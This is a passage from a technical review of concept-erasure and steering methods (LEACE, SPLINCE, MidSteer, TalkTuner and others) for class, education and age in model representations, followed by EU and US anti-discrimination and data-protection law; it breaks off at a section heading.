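He and colleagues tested both erasers on X-ray representations from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest images. The table gives AUROCs for patients whose images they had not used to fit the erasers. To detect the tube, they trained a linear classifier and a small neural network. Unless marked otherwise, the tube results come from whichever did better on validation data.

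| Test | Original | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, all images, diagnosis not given | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, images with the same diagnosis, linear classifier only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

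After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among images with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. An auditor who only compared the result for all images, 0.804, with the imputation ceiling of 0.886 would miss this and conclude that the representation reveals nothing about the tube beyond what the diagnosis does. The auditor would also conclude that TC-LEACE leaks more than LEACE, although the two leak about equally within diagnosis groups.

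LEACE reduced the linear classifier's AUROC for pneumothorax by 0.176, while TC-LEACE reduced it by only 0.042. As the theory predicts, 73% of the loss under LEACE came from comparisons between an image with a tube and one without. The AUROC for telling treated cases from images with neither condition fell from 0.949 to 0.614, but for untreated cases it fell only from 0.886 to 0.808. A hospital that used a linear classifier on the erased images would mainly miss patients whom doctors had already treated. The neural network lost little with either eraser because it could recover the diagnosis from nonlinear patterns.

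Neither eraser stopped a neural network from finding the tube. Part of the remaining linear leakage came from fitting the erasers on one set of patients and testing them on another. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the images they planned to release, the linear classifier scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The leakage that remained after LEACE is the kind the theorem shows to be unavoidable.

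The conditional method is weak when groups are small. Only 170 images showed a tube without a pneumothorax, and about 100 of them could be used to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. In the group without a pneumothorax, the linear classifier did better on new patients after TC-LEACE (0.651) than after LEACE (0.608).

He and colleagues also tested an edit proposed for medical images that, like EleutherAI's Oracle LEACE, relies on everyone's true label. After the edit, the neural network was better at predicting past treatment from the images, with its AUROC within diagnosis groups rising from 0.877 to 0.944. With two other image models, the AUROC rose by 0.066 and 0.142.

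### Results on 85 pairs of facial attributes

Because the X-rays provide only one pair of attributes, He and colleagues also used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. They chose 85 pairs of attributes, with one to predict and one to hide. Across these pairs, |β| ranged from 0 to 0.684, with the highest value for smiling and high cheekbones. They repeated every test with representations from four image models.

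After LEACE, the hidden attribute was still detectable among photographs of new people with the same task label, with average AUROCs of 0.860 to 0.900, depending on the image model. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original advantage over guessing, mainly because a neural network could still detect the attribute.

Global erasure did little harm to the task when the association was weak. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations (mean |β| = 0.226), it lowered the linear classifier's AUROC by 0.031 to 0.039 on comparisons between people who differed in the hidden attribute. TC-LEACE avoided about two-thirds of this loss. In the third with the weakest associations, TC-LEACE did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes two directions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, its improvement over LEACE was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

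Class indicators belong with the strongly associated pairs. If two normally distributed indicators correlate at 0.5 and an engineer splits each at its median, β is 1/3. So the choice between global and conditional erasure would matter for education and occupation, though probably less than for pneumothorax and chest tubes. An engineer can estimate the damage from erasure beforehand, because a formula from He and colleagues predicted it from the original representations with an average error of about 0.003.

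### Protecting the task signal

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, keep the global target but add a condition that protects the task. Their method, SPLINCE, looks for a projection P that satisfies

P Σ_XA = 0 and P Σ_XY = Σ_XY

where Σ_XA contains the representation's covariances with the attribute and Σ_XY its covariances with the task label. The first condition is the one that LEACE imposes. The second keeps every covariance with the task exactly as it was. Among the projections that meet both, SPLINCE picks the one that changes the representation least.

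Suppose education is the attribute to erase and income is the task in the three-column example. LEACE leaves I − 0.5E in the income column, which lowers the column's covariance with income from 1 to 0.75. SPLINCE multiplies this remainder by 4/3, which restores the covariance to 1. The R² for income is still 3/4, because rescaling can't bring back the part of income that education predicts.

Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if two linear erasers delete the same directions, a linear classifier trained afterwards without regularization (a penalty on large weights) makes identical predictions with either. He and colleagues confirmed this on the X-rays, where retrained linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009 between SPLINCE and LEACE. Since SPLINCE preserves the linear task signal by design, their theorem also implies that it leaves conditional leakage whenever the task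 and the attribute are associated.

SPLINCE is more useful when retraining is impractical, as it usually is with a language model. Holstege and colleagues tested it on prompts about professions, trying to remove gender stereotypes while preserving gender that is part of a word's definition. "Waitress" implies a gender by definition, while "plumber" and "nurse" do so only by stereotype. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" increased for each extra point on a score of how male a word is.

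| Model and eraser | By stereotype | By definition |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B, LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 7B, SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B, LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B, SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both erasers nearly eliminated the stereotype's effect. SPLINCE kept more of the definitional effect, but in Llama 2 it made that effect much larger than it was originally. Preserving a covariance does not preserve a model's behaviour. The increase may be the same kind of amplification as in the income column.

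Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in a model's middle layers, because it can change representations a lot to protect the task. It also protects only the concepts someone specifies, and Avitan and colleagues observe that engineers usually don't know which other concepts an erasure will damage.

### Attributes with many levels

He and colleagues prove their theorem for a binary task and a binary attribute. Part of it extends to education, age and class, because the mathematical identity behind it holds for any number of levels.

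For a task with two values, the theorem also holds for any number of education levels. If some level is more common at one task value than at the other, global and conditional guardedness together still eliminate the linear task signal.

When the task has more values, some of the signal can survive. Suppose the task is to recognize three equally common occupations whose workers have average education scores of −1, 0 and 1. A linear score that averages 0, 3 and 0 for these occupations has no covariance with average education, so it can satisfy both conditions and still identify the middle occupation. A score that rises from the least to the most educated occupation cannot survive. In general, ten occupations can differ in up to nine directions, and three levels of education rule out at most two of them. Erasure removes the signal that separates occupations by schooling, which a recruiter or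 careers adviser often needs.

The imputation ceiling needs a different form for attributes measured on a scale. If income is the task label, and income and education are jointly normal, income alone predicts education with an R² equal to their squared correlation, or 0.25 at a correlation of 0.5. A representation that contains no more information about education than income does can't predict it with a higher R².

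Task-conditional erasure removes more directions and needs more data as the number of attribute levels grows. With ten occupations and three levels of education, the label needs 20 independent numbers, and the eraser removes up to 20 directions. It also needs enough people in each of the 30 combinations, including rare ones such as professors who left school early. Age in years needs only one number per occupation, but the eraser then removes only linear trends with age within each occupation.

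SPLINCE works with attributes and tasks that have several levels or continuous values. In one experiment, the attribute was a comment's language (English, German or French), and the task was to recognize toxic comments with a regularized classifier. The more closely language and toxicity were linked in the training data, the more SPLINCE outperformed LEACE on test data without the link.

But its two conditions can contradict each other. In the three-column example, no projection can erase education, income and occupation while protecting class, because the covariances with class are the sum of the covariances with the three indicators. Setting all of the indicators' covariances to zero also sets those with class to zero.

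## Steering among several levels of class, education or age

To steer a representation to a particular level, such as having finished secondary school, an engineer needs to know where that level lies relative to the others in the model.

### Adding, projecting out and moving to a point

Let h be a model's activation and s the difference between two groups' average activations. The simplest operation adds a multiple of s:

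h′ = h + αs

The other operations use u, which is s rescaled to length one, and ⟨h, u⟩, the activation's position along that direction. Projecting out sets the position to zero:

h′ = h − ⟨h, u⟩u

Affine editing sets it to any chosen number b:

h′ = h − (⟨h, u⟩ − b)u

Suppose low-status users average 2 along a class direction and high-status users average 10. The table shows what each operation does to a low-status user at 3 and a high-status user at 10.

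| Operation | Low-status user | High-status user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 10 |
| Add the difference between the averages (8) | 11 | 18 |
| Project out | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract the component twice | −3 | −10 |
| Move to the midpoint (b = 6) | 6 | 6 |
| Move to the high-status average (b = 10) | 10 | 10 |

Adding moves both users by the same amount, so they remain as easy to tell apart as before. The low-status user lands near the high-status average, and the high-status user overshoots it. Projecting out moves both users to the same position, but that position is beyond the low-status average, so the model may treat both as poor. Subtracting the component twice swaps the groups only when the reflection is around the right centre. Here it sends both users to positions outside either group, whereas reflecting around 6 would put them at 9 and 2. Gaintseva and colleagues avoid this problem in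 their proofs connecting projection and reflection to LEACE by assuming standardized representations, which average zero.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested affine editing on simulated hiring. Models decided whether to interview candidates whose CVs differed only in signs of race or gender. With a simple prompt, an instruction not to discriminate was enough to prevent bias. When the prompt included a company's name, location and culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

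To correct this in four open models, they computed directions for race and gender from a separate set of synthetic prompts. They then moved every activation in every layer along these directions to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. The gaps usually fell below one point and never exceeded 2.5. In early trials, projecting the directions out had worked for two of the models but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Even the midpoint edit lowered the smaller Gemma 3 model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 3.7 points, compared with 0.1 to 1.1 points for the other three models.

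Karvonen and Marks also tested anonymized CVs in which a college was the only clue to race. They added an alumni network from either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white and in the same cities. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse. The same race edit, which was not derived from these colleges, removed most of the gap. In this test and one with a highly selective employer, the edit reduced gaps of up to 7.6 points, mostly to below 2.5.

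The edit can therefore weaken a proxy's effect, at least where a model responds to the proxy because of the attribute behind it. But Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college also signals prestige, region and academic focus. It may signal class too, and because Black and white Americans differ greatly in wealth, a direction for race probably contains some information about class. The test can't show which of these the edit removed. It also covered only two races and two genders, and the researchers suggest that other attributes may require editing several directions at once.

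### Three levels of education

With several levels, affine editing needs the average of each. For k levels, let P project onto the directions in which the averages differ, of which there are at most k − 1, and let t be a target point. Then

h′ = h − P(h − t)

If t is the graduates' average, everyone ends up looking like an average graduate in those directions and keeps everything else.

The earlier example of three levels in a plane can be given coordinates, with the average early leaver at (0, 0), the average person who stopped after secondary school at (2, 3) and the average graduate at (4, 0). Comparing only the two extremes gives the direction (4, 0). Adding half of this to the early-leaver average gives (2, 0), which is 2 away from both extremes but 3 away from the secondary-school average, so halving the strength does not produce the middle level.

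The engineer could instead subtract the average of the other two groups from the secondary-school average, which gives the direction (0, 3). Adding this moves an early leaver to (0, 3), which is closer to the secondary-school average but still 2 away. No single direction takes both early leavers and graduates to that average, because an early leaver has to move by (2, 3) and a graduate by (−2, 3).

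If the engineer knows a person's current level, the exact shift is

h′ = h + (target average − current average)

This preserves differences between people at the same level, so an unusually formal writer remains unusually formal. But it requires knowing each person's current level. If the engineer mistakes a graduate for an early leaver and steers them towards "graduate", they end up in the wrong place, at (8, 0). Affine editing doesn't need the current level, but it removes the differences within each level, along with any vocabulary or topic information that lies in the same directions.

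Age is even harder to steer if a model represents ages along a curve, because a straight line from its average representation of 20-year-olds to that of 60-year-olds then misses its representation of 40-year-olds.

### Which point is neutral

To make a model ignore education, an engineer moves everyone's representation to the same point along the directions that encode it. The choice of point hardly matters for equal treatment, since those directions no longer distinguish anyone, but it does affect the model's output for everyone. Depending on the point, a tutoring model might give all students the simple explanation or all of them the full one. Karvonen and Marks checked for this kind of side effect in hiring, and in settings without bias their edit changed the overall acceptance rate by at most 1.8 percentage points.

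The midpoint is an obvious choice of neutral point between two groups. But if three class levels are evenly spaced along a line, the midpoint between the extremes is the middle level, so steering to it means treating everyone as middle class.

LEACE uses the population average, which depends on who is in the sample. If 10% of people left school early, 30% stopped after secondary school and 60% have a degree, the average in the triangle example is (3, 0.9), which is closer to the graduates than to either of the other groups.

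A third option is the state of a model that has no clues about the person. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, use the average activation over inputs that the model associates with neither of two groups. They move each activation to that neutral position and then steer it by a graded amount:

h′ = h − ⟨h − h₀, u⟩u + λv

Here h₀ is the neutral average and v is the direction, scaled so that values of λ from −1 to 1 cover the range of the model's own associations. They run the model at eleven values of λ and fit a straight line to its decisions. The slope measures how much the decisions depend on the attribute.

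The slope can vary with the texts used to find the direction. In simulated trials with Saul 7B, a legal model, increasing λ by one towards "Black" raised the conviction rate by 19.7 points when the direction came from dialect, but by 4.6 points when it came from texts in which people wrote as members of a racial group. The two directions also came from different layers, which may explain some of the gap. For the other three models, the two slopes were similar. A class direction computed from hobbies might also differ from one computed from spelling.

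Cyberey and colleagues tested only gender and race, each as a scale between two groups. A straight line through three levels of education would not show that a model favours the middle level, because the rise towards that level and the fall after it would cancel out.

An input without clues is not necessarily neutral, since a model may assume a default, as some seem to do with "adult". When Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to steer towards "no information", they pushed one model towards high status.

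### Moving one level onto another

The swap and the deletion are two settings of one formula. Gaintseva and colleagues write the matrix that multiplies the representation as

A = I − β W⁺(WΣ)(WΣ)⁺W

where W whitens the representation, as in LEACE, and Σ contains the representation's covariances with the concept. At β = 1 this is LEACE, and all covariances become zero. At β = 2 every covariance changes sign, which swaps the concept with its absence.

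MidSteer, their method for moving one concept to another, has separate indicators for the source and the target. For example, Z₁ could be 1 for early leavers and Z₂ could be 1 for graduates. The method requires

Cov(AX + b, Z₁) = Cov(X, Z₂)

so that the new representation is related to leaving school early as the old one was to having a degree. Among all the linear maps that achieve this, MidSteer uses the one that changes the representation least:

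A = I + W⁺(WΣ₂ − WΣ₁)(WΣ₁)⁺W

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariances with the two indicators. If nobody belongs to the target, Σ₂ is zero and the formula reduces to LEACE.

This works well when source and target are two of many concepts. Gaintseva and colleagues made an image generator draw motorcycles in place of horses, and scored how well its pictures matched the word "motorcycle". When asked for motorcycles, the generator scored 70.7 both before the edit and after MidSteer, but only 53.3 after the two-way swap, which had turned motorcycles into horses.

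Levels of education are different because together they cover everybody. MidSteer keeps the average of the whole dataset fixed, so if early leavers move up, the others have to move down on average. This effect is negligible if the source is rare, as horses are among all possible pictures, but not if it is a third of the population. In the extreme case, the representation is a single coordinate, and three equally common levels average 0 (early leavers), 1 (the middle level) and 2 (graduates). Moving early leavers to 2 then requires the formula 2 − x, which also moves graduates to 0, so MidSteer makes the two-way swap it was meant to avoid.

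The formula also depends on group sizes, because covariance with an indicator is proportional to the group's share. If graduates are three times as common as early leavers, the formula moves early leavers to a point three times as far from the overall average as the graduates are. An engineer can avoid this by weighting the two levels equally. Gaintseva and colleagues state the method for several source and target pairs at once, but each of their experiments moves a single concept.

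### Decoding to any level

The conditional autoencoder from Simai and colleagues doesn't require levels to lie along a line or in a plane. To steer to the level c′, an engineer gives the decoder d the erased code e(h) together with c′:

h′ = d(e(h), c′)

The same trained network can produce any level that occurred in training. Simai and colleagues prove that the conversion is exact under the conditions of their erasure theorem, plus the condition that every reshuffling of the other content changes its distribution. Without this added condition, the network could turn a person's question about medicine into one about holidays whenever it changed their education level.

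They tested conversion among several levels only in their simulation, in which four levels of an attribute were increasingly correlated with one of three hidden quantities. Because they had built the data, they could calculate the correct result of each conversion, which is the same content at a different level.

| Correlation behind the four levels | Squared error of the conversion | Squared error without conversion | Classifier reads the target level |
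|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 1.530 | 100% |
| 0.50 | 0.056 | 1.533 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 0.118 | 1.537 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.206 | 1.544 | 100% |

The error grew nineteenfold, though it remained far below the error without conversion. None of this was visible in the classifier's output. An engineer who checks only whether a probe classifies the person as a graduate after steering will not notice that the person's income has shifted too. At the strongest correlations, the correct answer also describes people who hardly exist, such as someone with the lowest education and everything that normally goes with the highest.

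With real language models, they steered only attributes with two values. On biographies processed by Llama 2 7B, replacing the activation once made the model favour words for the opposite gender 99.2% of the time. But repeating this for each new word made the text less natural. Perplexity, which measures how surprising the unmodified model finds a text, rose from 2.28 to 8.97. A gentler version adds only the difference between two decodings:

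h′ = h + β[d(e(h), c′) − d(e(h), c)]

where c is the current value. With β = 1, perplexity was 2.46 and the model favoured the target gender 89.5% of the time. To remove toxic language, the researchers simply treated every activation as toxic. That shortcut isn't available for three levels of education, because the correction that turns an early leaver into a graduate is too large for someone who finished secondary school.

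Steering these biographies did not erase the original gender. A new probe predicted it with 78.1% accuracy before any steering and 99.3% after the researchers added a direction towards the opposite gender. This shifted women's and men's biographies in opposite directions, which made them easier to tell apart. After the autoencoder's conversion, accuracy was 63.3%.

### TalkTuner

The best-known attempt to steer class, education and age in a chatbot is TalkTuner, which Chen, Wu and colleagues built for *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). It displays the chatbot's assumptions about its user and lets the user change them. They used Llama 2 Chat 13B, a weak model by current standards.

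The researchers used GPT-3.5 and the Llama model to generate 13,900 conversations, each with a user at a specified level of one attribute. They then trained two sets of linear probes, with each probe distinguishing one level from all other levels of the same attribute. Reading probes used the activation after an added sentence beginning "I think the education of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute. Control probes used the activation at the end of the user's last message. To steer the model, the researchers multiplied a probe's weights by a fixed strength and added the result to the activations in ten layers.

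They then wrote 30 questions per attribute whose answers might depend on it, such as which car to buy or how carbon dating works. The model answered each question twice, once steered towards each of two contrasting levels. GPT-4 then had to match the answers to the levels, which guessing would get right half the time.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Child, adolescent, adult, older adult | Male, female | Some schooling, high school, college and beyond | Lower, middle, upper |
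| Levels compared | Adolescent, older adult | Male, female | Some schooling, college and beyond | Lower, upper |
| Accuracy of reading probes | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Accuracy of control probes | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Steering success, reading probes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Steering success, control probes | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The reading probes were better at detecting every attribute but worse at steering it, so a direction that identifies a person's class well is not necessarily the right one to change for steering.

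Steering sometimes changed the model's factual claims as well as its advice. When a user in Los Angeles asked how to get to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. A participant in their user study asked for a 10-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the model shortened the trip to 8 days when he lowered his status.

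The success rates don't measure steering to the middle levels. A model that could give only "simple" and "advanced" answers could score 1.00 on education without representing high school at all. Probes that separate one level from the rest are also especially weak in the middle, because moving away from "high school" doesn't determine whether to go up or down. In the triangle example, subtracting that direction from the secondary-school average gives (2, 0), which is equally far from early leavers and graduates.

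The user study can't fill this gap. TalkTuner's guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns. But all 19 participants had a degree, 11 were women, and almost certainly all were in the "adult" age group, so always guessing "adult, female, college" would have been right about 86% of the time.

Chen and colleagues state that they assumed the model represents the attributes independently. Their success rates don't test this, because GPT-4 judged each answer only on the attribute they had steered. Lowering the user's education apparently also made the model treat the user as younger, which suggests the assumption was wrong. They defined "some schooling" as anything below high school, which covers both children and adults who left school early. When they steered the model towards this level, it explained supply and demand with toys and sad children, and molecular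 biology as a message from a "big kid" to a "little kid".

The training conversations may have caused some of this. GPT-4 checked them for unintended attributes and found them at a rate of at most 1.3%. But it couldn't determine a user's education unless the conversation stated it, so it would have had trouble detecting when education was mixed with another attribute.

Neplenbroek and colleagues later tried to steer status with probe weights, and the resulting answers hardly mentioned the user's status. This is also hard to reconcile with TalkTuner's results. In TalkTuner's evaluation, however, GPT-4 could match two answers to two levels from some difference in tone or content, without an explicit mention of status.

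### Spillover to other attributes

Yan and colleagues measured what happens to one attribute when someone removes another. They worked with conversations that contained cues to two attributes at once, such as race and age, and ended in a request for films. For each attribute, they averaged the difference between activations with and without the cue. They then subtracted whatever this direction shared with the other attribute's direction and applied

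h′ = h − α⟨h, v⟩v

where v is the resulting direction with length one. Three models, three pairs of attributes and two possible targets per pair gave 18 settings. In seven of them, the share of films stereotypically associated with the target attribute fell significantly. In three of those seven, the share associated with the other attribute did not change.

The effect was most specific in Mistral 7B, where removing gender lowered the share of gender-typed films by 17 percentage points and left race-typed films almost unchanged. In Qwen3 8B, race-typed films fell by 13 points and age-typed films by 10, although the researchers had made the two directions perpendicular. Perpendicular directions therefore don't guarantee independent effects on the answers.

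For each setting, the researchers reported the strength that reduced the target most, which makes the method look more effective. They also tried strengths up to α = 5, although only α = 1 deletes the cue. At α = 5, a position of 3 becomes −12, so the edit reverses the cue and makes it four times as strong. Reversing a gender cue has a plausible meaning, but the reverse of a child cue could be an adult, an older adult or nothing in particular. The largest reductions in race-typed films for Qwen3 8B came at α = 5, so they are evidence about strong steering rather than erasure.

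Yan and colleagues also found that a weighted sum of the internal changes from two single cues reconstructed much of the change from both together. In Llama 3 8B, the average weights were 0.84 for race and 0.80 for gender. With both cues present, film recommendations shifted 28% to 38% less than the sum of the separate shifts, a larger reduction than the weights suggest. Steering strengths tuned separately for education and income will therefore probably have different effects when used together.

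The clearest measurement of spillover comes from *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026). The researchers steered three small models along two scales from the World Values Survey, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression. They gave the models dilemmas with two options instead of asking for their opinions, and recorded the probability of each choice. One dilemma was whether to support replacing religious holidays at work with elective ones. They computed the steering directions from 300 dilemmas and tested them on 300 others.

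Control was measured as the movement along the unintended scale divided by the movement along the intended one, so a ratio of 0 would mean perfect control. The ratio averaged 0.72 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.77 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.81 for Qwen3 4B. Adding a prompt that described a person from a particular country lowered Llama's ratio to 0.53 but made little difference to the others. Stronger steering did not help, because the models stopped moving along the scales beyond a strength of about 0.5 to 0.6.

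The two scales are also correlated across real countries, at 0.474. Dang and colleagues conclude that the coupling inside the models reflects a real dependency. This is plausible but hard to confirm from one pair of scales. The ratios are not in standard deviations, so they can't be compared directly with the correlation. The dilemmas may also have contributed to the coupling, because the secular and self-expressive options are each often the more liberal choice, and a direction for "liberal" would move a model along both scales.

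The correlation of 0.474 is close to the correlation of 0.48 between education and income among American adults in 2004. If language models learn such links from text, steering education could well shift a model's assumptions about income by a similar amount, but cultural values alone are not enough to infer this.

### The missing experiment on class and education

Some spillover is justified. Someone who learns only that a person has a degree should raise their estimate of that person's income. At a correlation of 0.5, one standard deviation more education predicts about half a standard deviation more income, if the relationship is linear. A model that makes this adjustment after steering is right on average. But if the user has already stated their income, steering education should not change the model's estimate of it.

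Chen and colleagues steered education but scored the answers only for education. Yan and colleagues measured effects on a second attribute, but only for race, gender and age. No experiment has yet steered education through all its levels while measuring income, occupation and age.

The study could start with conversations for nine kinds of user, combining three levels of education with three of income. These should include uncommon combinations, such as well-paid people who left school early. A second set of conversations would state the user's education but not their income. The researchers would move every user to each of the other education levels, using a direction between the lowest and highest levels, an edit based on the averages for all three levels, and a conditional autoencoder. After each move, they would ask the model for advice and use probes to estimate all four attributes.

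The results for "secondary school" would show whether a method can reach a middle level. Comparing users who had stated their income with users who had not would separate reasonable inference from error, since gaining a degree should make only the second group appear richer. The age estimates would show whether a model still writes for a child when told that an adult has had little schooling.

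## Which correlates should be removed and which may stay

Erasing class from a model's representations also removes information about education, and an engineer has to decide whether that is a loss. The strength of the correlation isn't enough to decide this, because education is both a marker of class and a qualification for jobs.

### Why correlations do not settle the question

A degree can be a good reason to hire someone at one firm and mostly a class marker at another, even if both firms have the same data on class, education and ratings. Suppose that at both firms, 60% of applicants from well-off families have a degree, compared with 30% of those from poor families. In both groups, managers later rate 80% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates as good workers. At the first firm, graduates get higher ratings because their degrees taught them skills that the work requires. At the second,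 the work requires nothing that universities teach, but managers give higher ratings to people who talk like graduates. Because the data are the same, every correlation and every probe gives the same result at both firms.

Some legal scholars try to separate such cases by asking what causes the correlation. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* adopts their definition, under which a feature is a discriminatory proxy if it predicts the outcome because the protected attribute affects the outcome. Part-time work is a proxy for gender if it predicts fewer car accidents only because women drive more safely and more often work part-time. A hiring model that infers qualifications from vocabulary may disadvantage religious applicants, because education tends to change vocabulary and can weaken religious belief. This would not count as proxy discrimination, since vocabulary predicts qualifications because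 of education, not religion. The answer is less clear for class, because family background affects both how long people study and how they speak.

Age raises the same problem. Most parents would want a model to recommend different films to a child, as the models that Yan and colleagues tested did. But TalkTuner's chatbot also wrote as if for a child when its user supposedly had little schooling, even though such a user may be an adult. Erasing age completely would prevent this mistake, but it would also stop models from choosing suitable films for children.

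### Which attributes the law protects

The main EU law on age discrimination is the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000), which covers work and training. In the United States, the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), sets out the grounds on which lenders may not discriminate. The table compares these laws with three others.

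| Law | Where it applies | Age | Class, income and education |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Directive 2000/78/EC | Employment, vocational training and guidance | Protected | Not listed |
| US Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Employment | Protected from age 40 | Not listed |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit | Protected if the applicant can legally sign a contract | Only income from public assistance |
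| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 14 | The rights in the Convention | Only as "other status" | "Social origin" and "property" |
| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, Article 21 | EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law | Protected | "Social origin" and "property" |

None of these laws lists education. The clauses on social origin and property mainly bind public authorities, so they are of limited use against a private company's chatbot. Some national laws go further. Since 2016, for example, France has banned discrimination against people who are vulnerable because of their economic situation, and the ban applies to private employers too.

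Elsewhere, the law often protects poor people only if their poverty is correlated with an attribute that it does list. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a hypothetical employer that trains a model to find good employees, defined as those who are rarely late. Poorer employees live further from work and are late more often. If immigrants are poorer on average, the model puts them at a disadvantage, and they may have a claim based on ethnic origin. A poor employee from the majority population suffers the same disadvantage but usually has no claim.

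The EU directive protects age less strictly than its other grounds. Member states may allow people to be treated differently by age if this serves a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. The directive's examples include special conditions that protect young workers, minimum levels of experience, and a maximum recruitment age for jobs that require long training. According to a European Commission text, courts must apply this test rigorously to prevent stereotyping, but the test allows for age-linked characteristics where they are justified. The directive doesn't cover film recommendations, but its reasoning supports adapting them for children.

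### How the law treats proxies

Both EU and US law distinguish treating someone worse because of a protected attribute from applying a neutral rule that disadvantages one group. The EU terms are direct and indirect discrimination, and the US terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact.

Under the EU directive, a neutral rule that disadvantages people of a particular age is lawful only if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. An employer that considers only people who graduated in the past three years will exclude most older applicants, so it would have to show that the job needs recent graduates.

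American disparate-impact law began with a case about education. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high-school diploma for all but its lowest-paid jobs. The requirement excluded far more Black than white workers, and the company could not show that it was related to the work. The same requirement could have been lawful for a job that needed what high schools teach. The Court has since allowed disparate-impact claims over age discrimination in employment and over housing discrimination.

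Using a proxy can also count as direct discrimination if the proxy is close enough to the protected attribute. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* describes a British case about a swimming pool that let people in free once they reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Men aged 60 to 64 had to pay while women of the same age did not, so the court treated the rule as direct sex discrimination. British courts require that everyone the rule disadvantages has the protected attribute. The EU's highest court is somewhat more flexible, but it has held that country of birth isn't enough to establish ethnic origin.

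The difference matters because employers can justify indirect discrimination but generally not direct discrimination, with age as the main exception. Education is far too loosely related to age or ethnicity to count as a direct proxy, so using it will normally raise only indirect discrimination. Deleting the protected attribute from the data is no defence in either case. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) makes this point about British law, under which a model that does not use sex as an input can still discriminate directly through an exact proxy, whatever its developers intended.

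In April 2026, the CFPB changed US law on proxies in lending by issuing a rule stating that credit law does not allow disparate-impact claims. The agency argues that the statute contains no language about effects, unlike other laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed such claims. But a 1976 Senate report says that courts and agencies may look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives, and regulators relied on that history for almost fifty years. According to Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a legal blog, lenders still may not deliberately use neutral criteria as stand-ins for a protected attribute, and the rule does not affect housing or state laws.

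In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Two organizations sued over the credit rule on 29 October. They argue that the old rule banned only harmful practices with no legitimate business justification (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). If the new rule stands, a lender that uses education without intending to discriminate will face much less risk under federal credit law, even if the effect on older applicants is large.

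### Collecting class and age data in order to erase them

Engineers need labels to fit an eraser, and European law makes labels for class, education and age easier to collect than many others. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts special categories of data such as ethnicity, religion and health. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that age and gender are not among them, and neither are education, income or class. A company still needs a legal basis for collecting the data, and *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) explains that it may not reuse them for a purpose incompatible with the original one. For example, a bank that asks about parents' jobs to erase class should not use the answers for marketing.

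Engineers may also need ethnicity data, since people of different ethnic groups often have different incomes at the same level of schooling. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems use special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists conditions for this use, including that providers explain in writing why other data would not do and delete the data once they have corrected the bias. Providers can meet these conditions more easily with LEACE than with Oracle LEACE, which still needs everyone's labels after fitting. Deletion makes later audits harder, because checking an updated model for traces of ethnicity requires new labels.

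*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that lenders in the United States have to ensure fairness without collecting or using an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The paper's list does not include age.

### Three positions on what to remove

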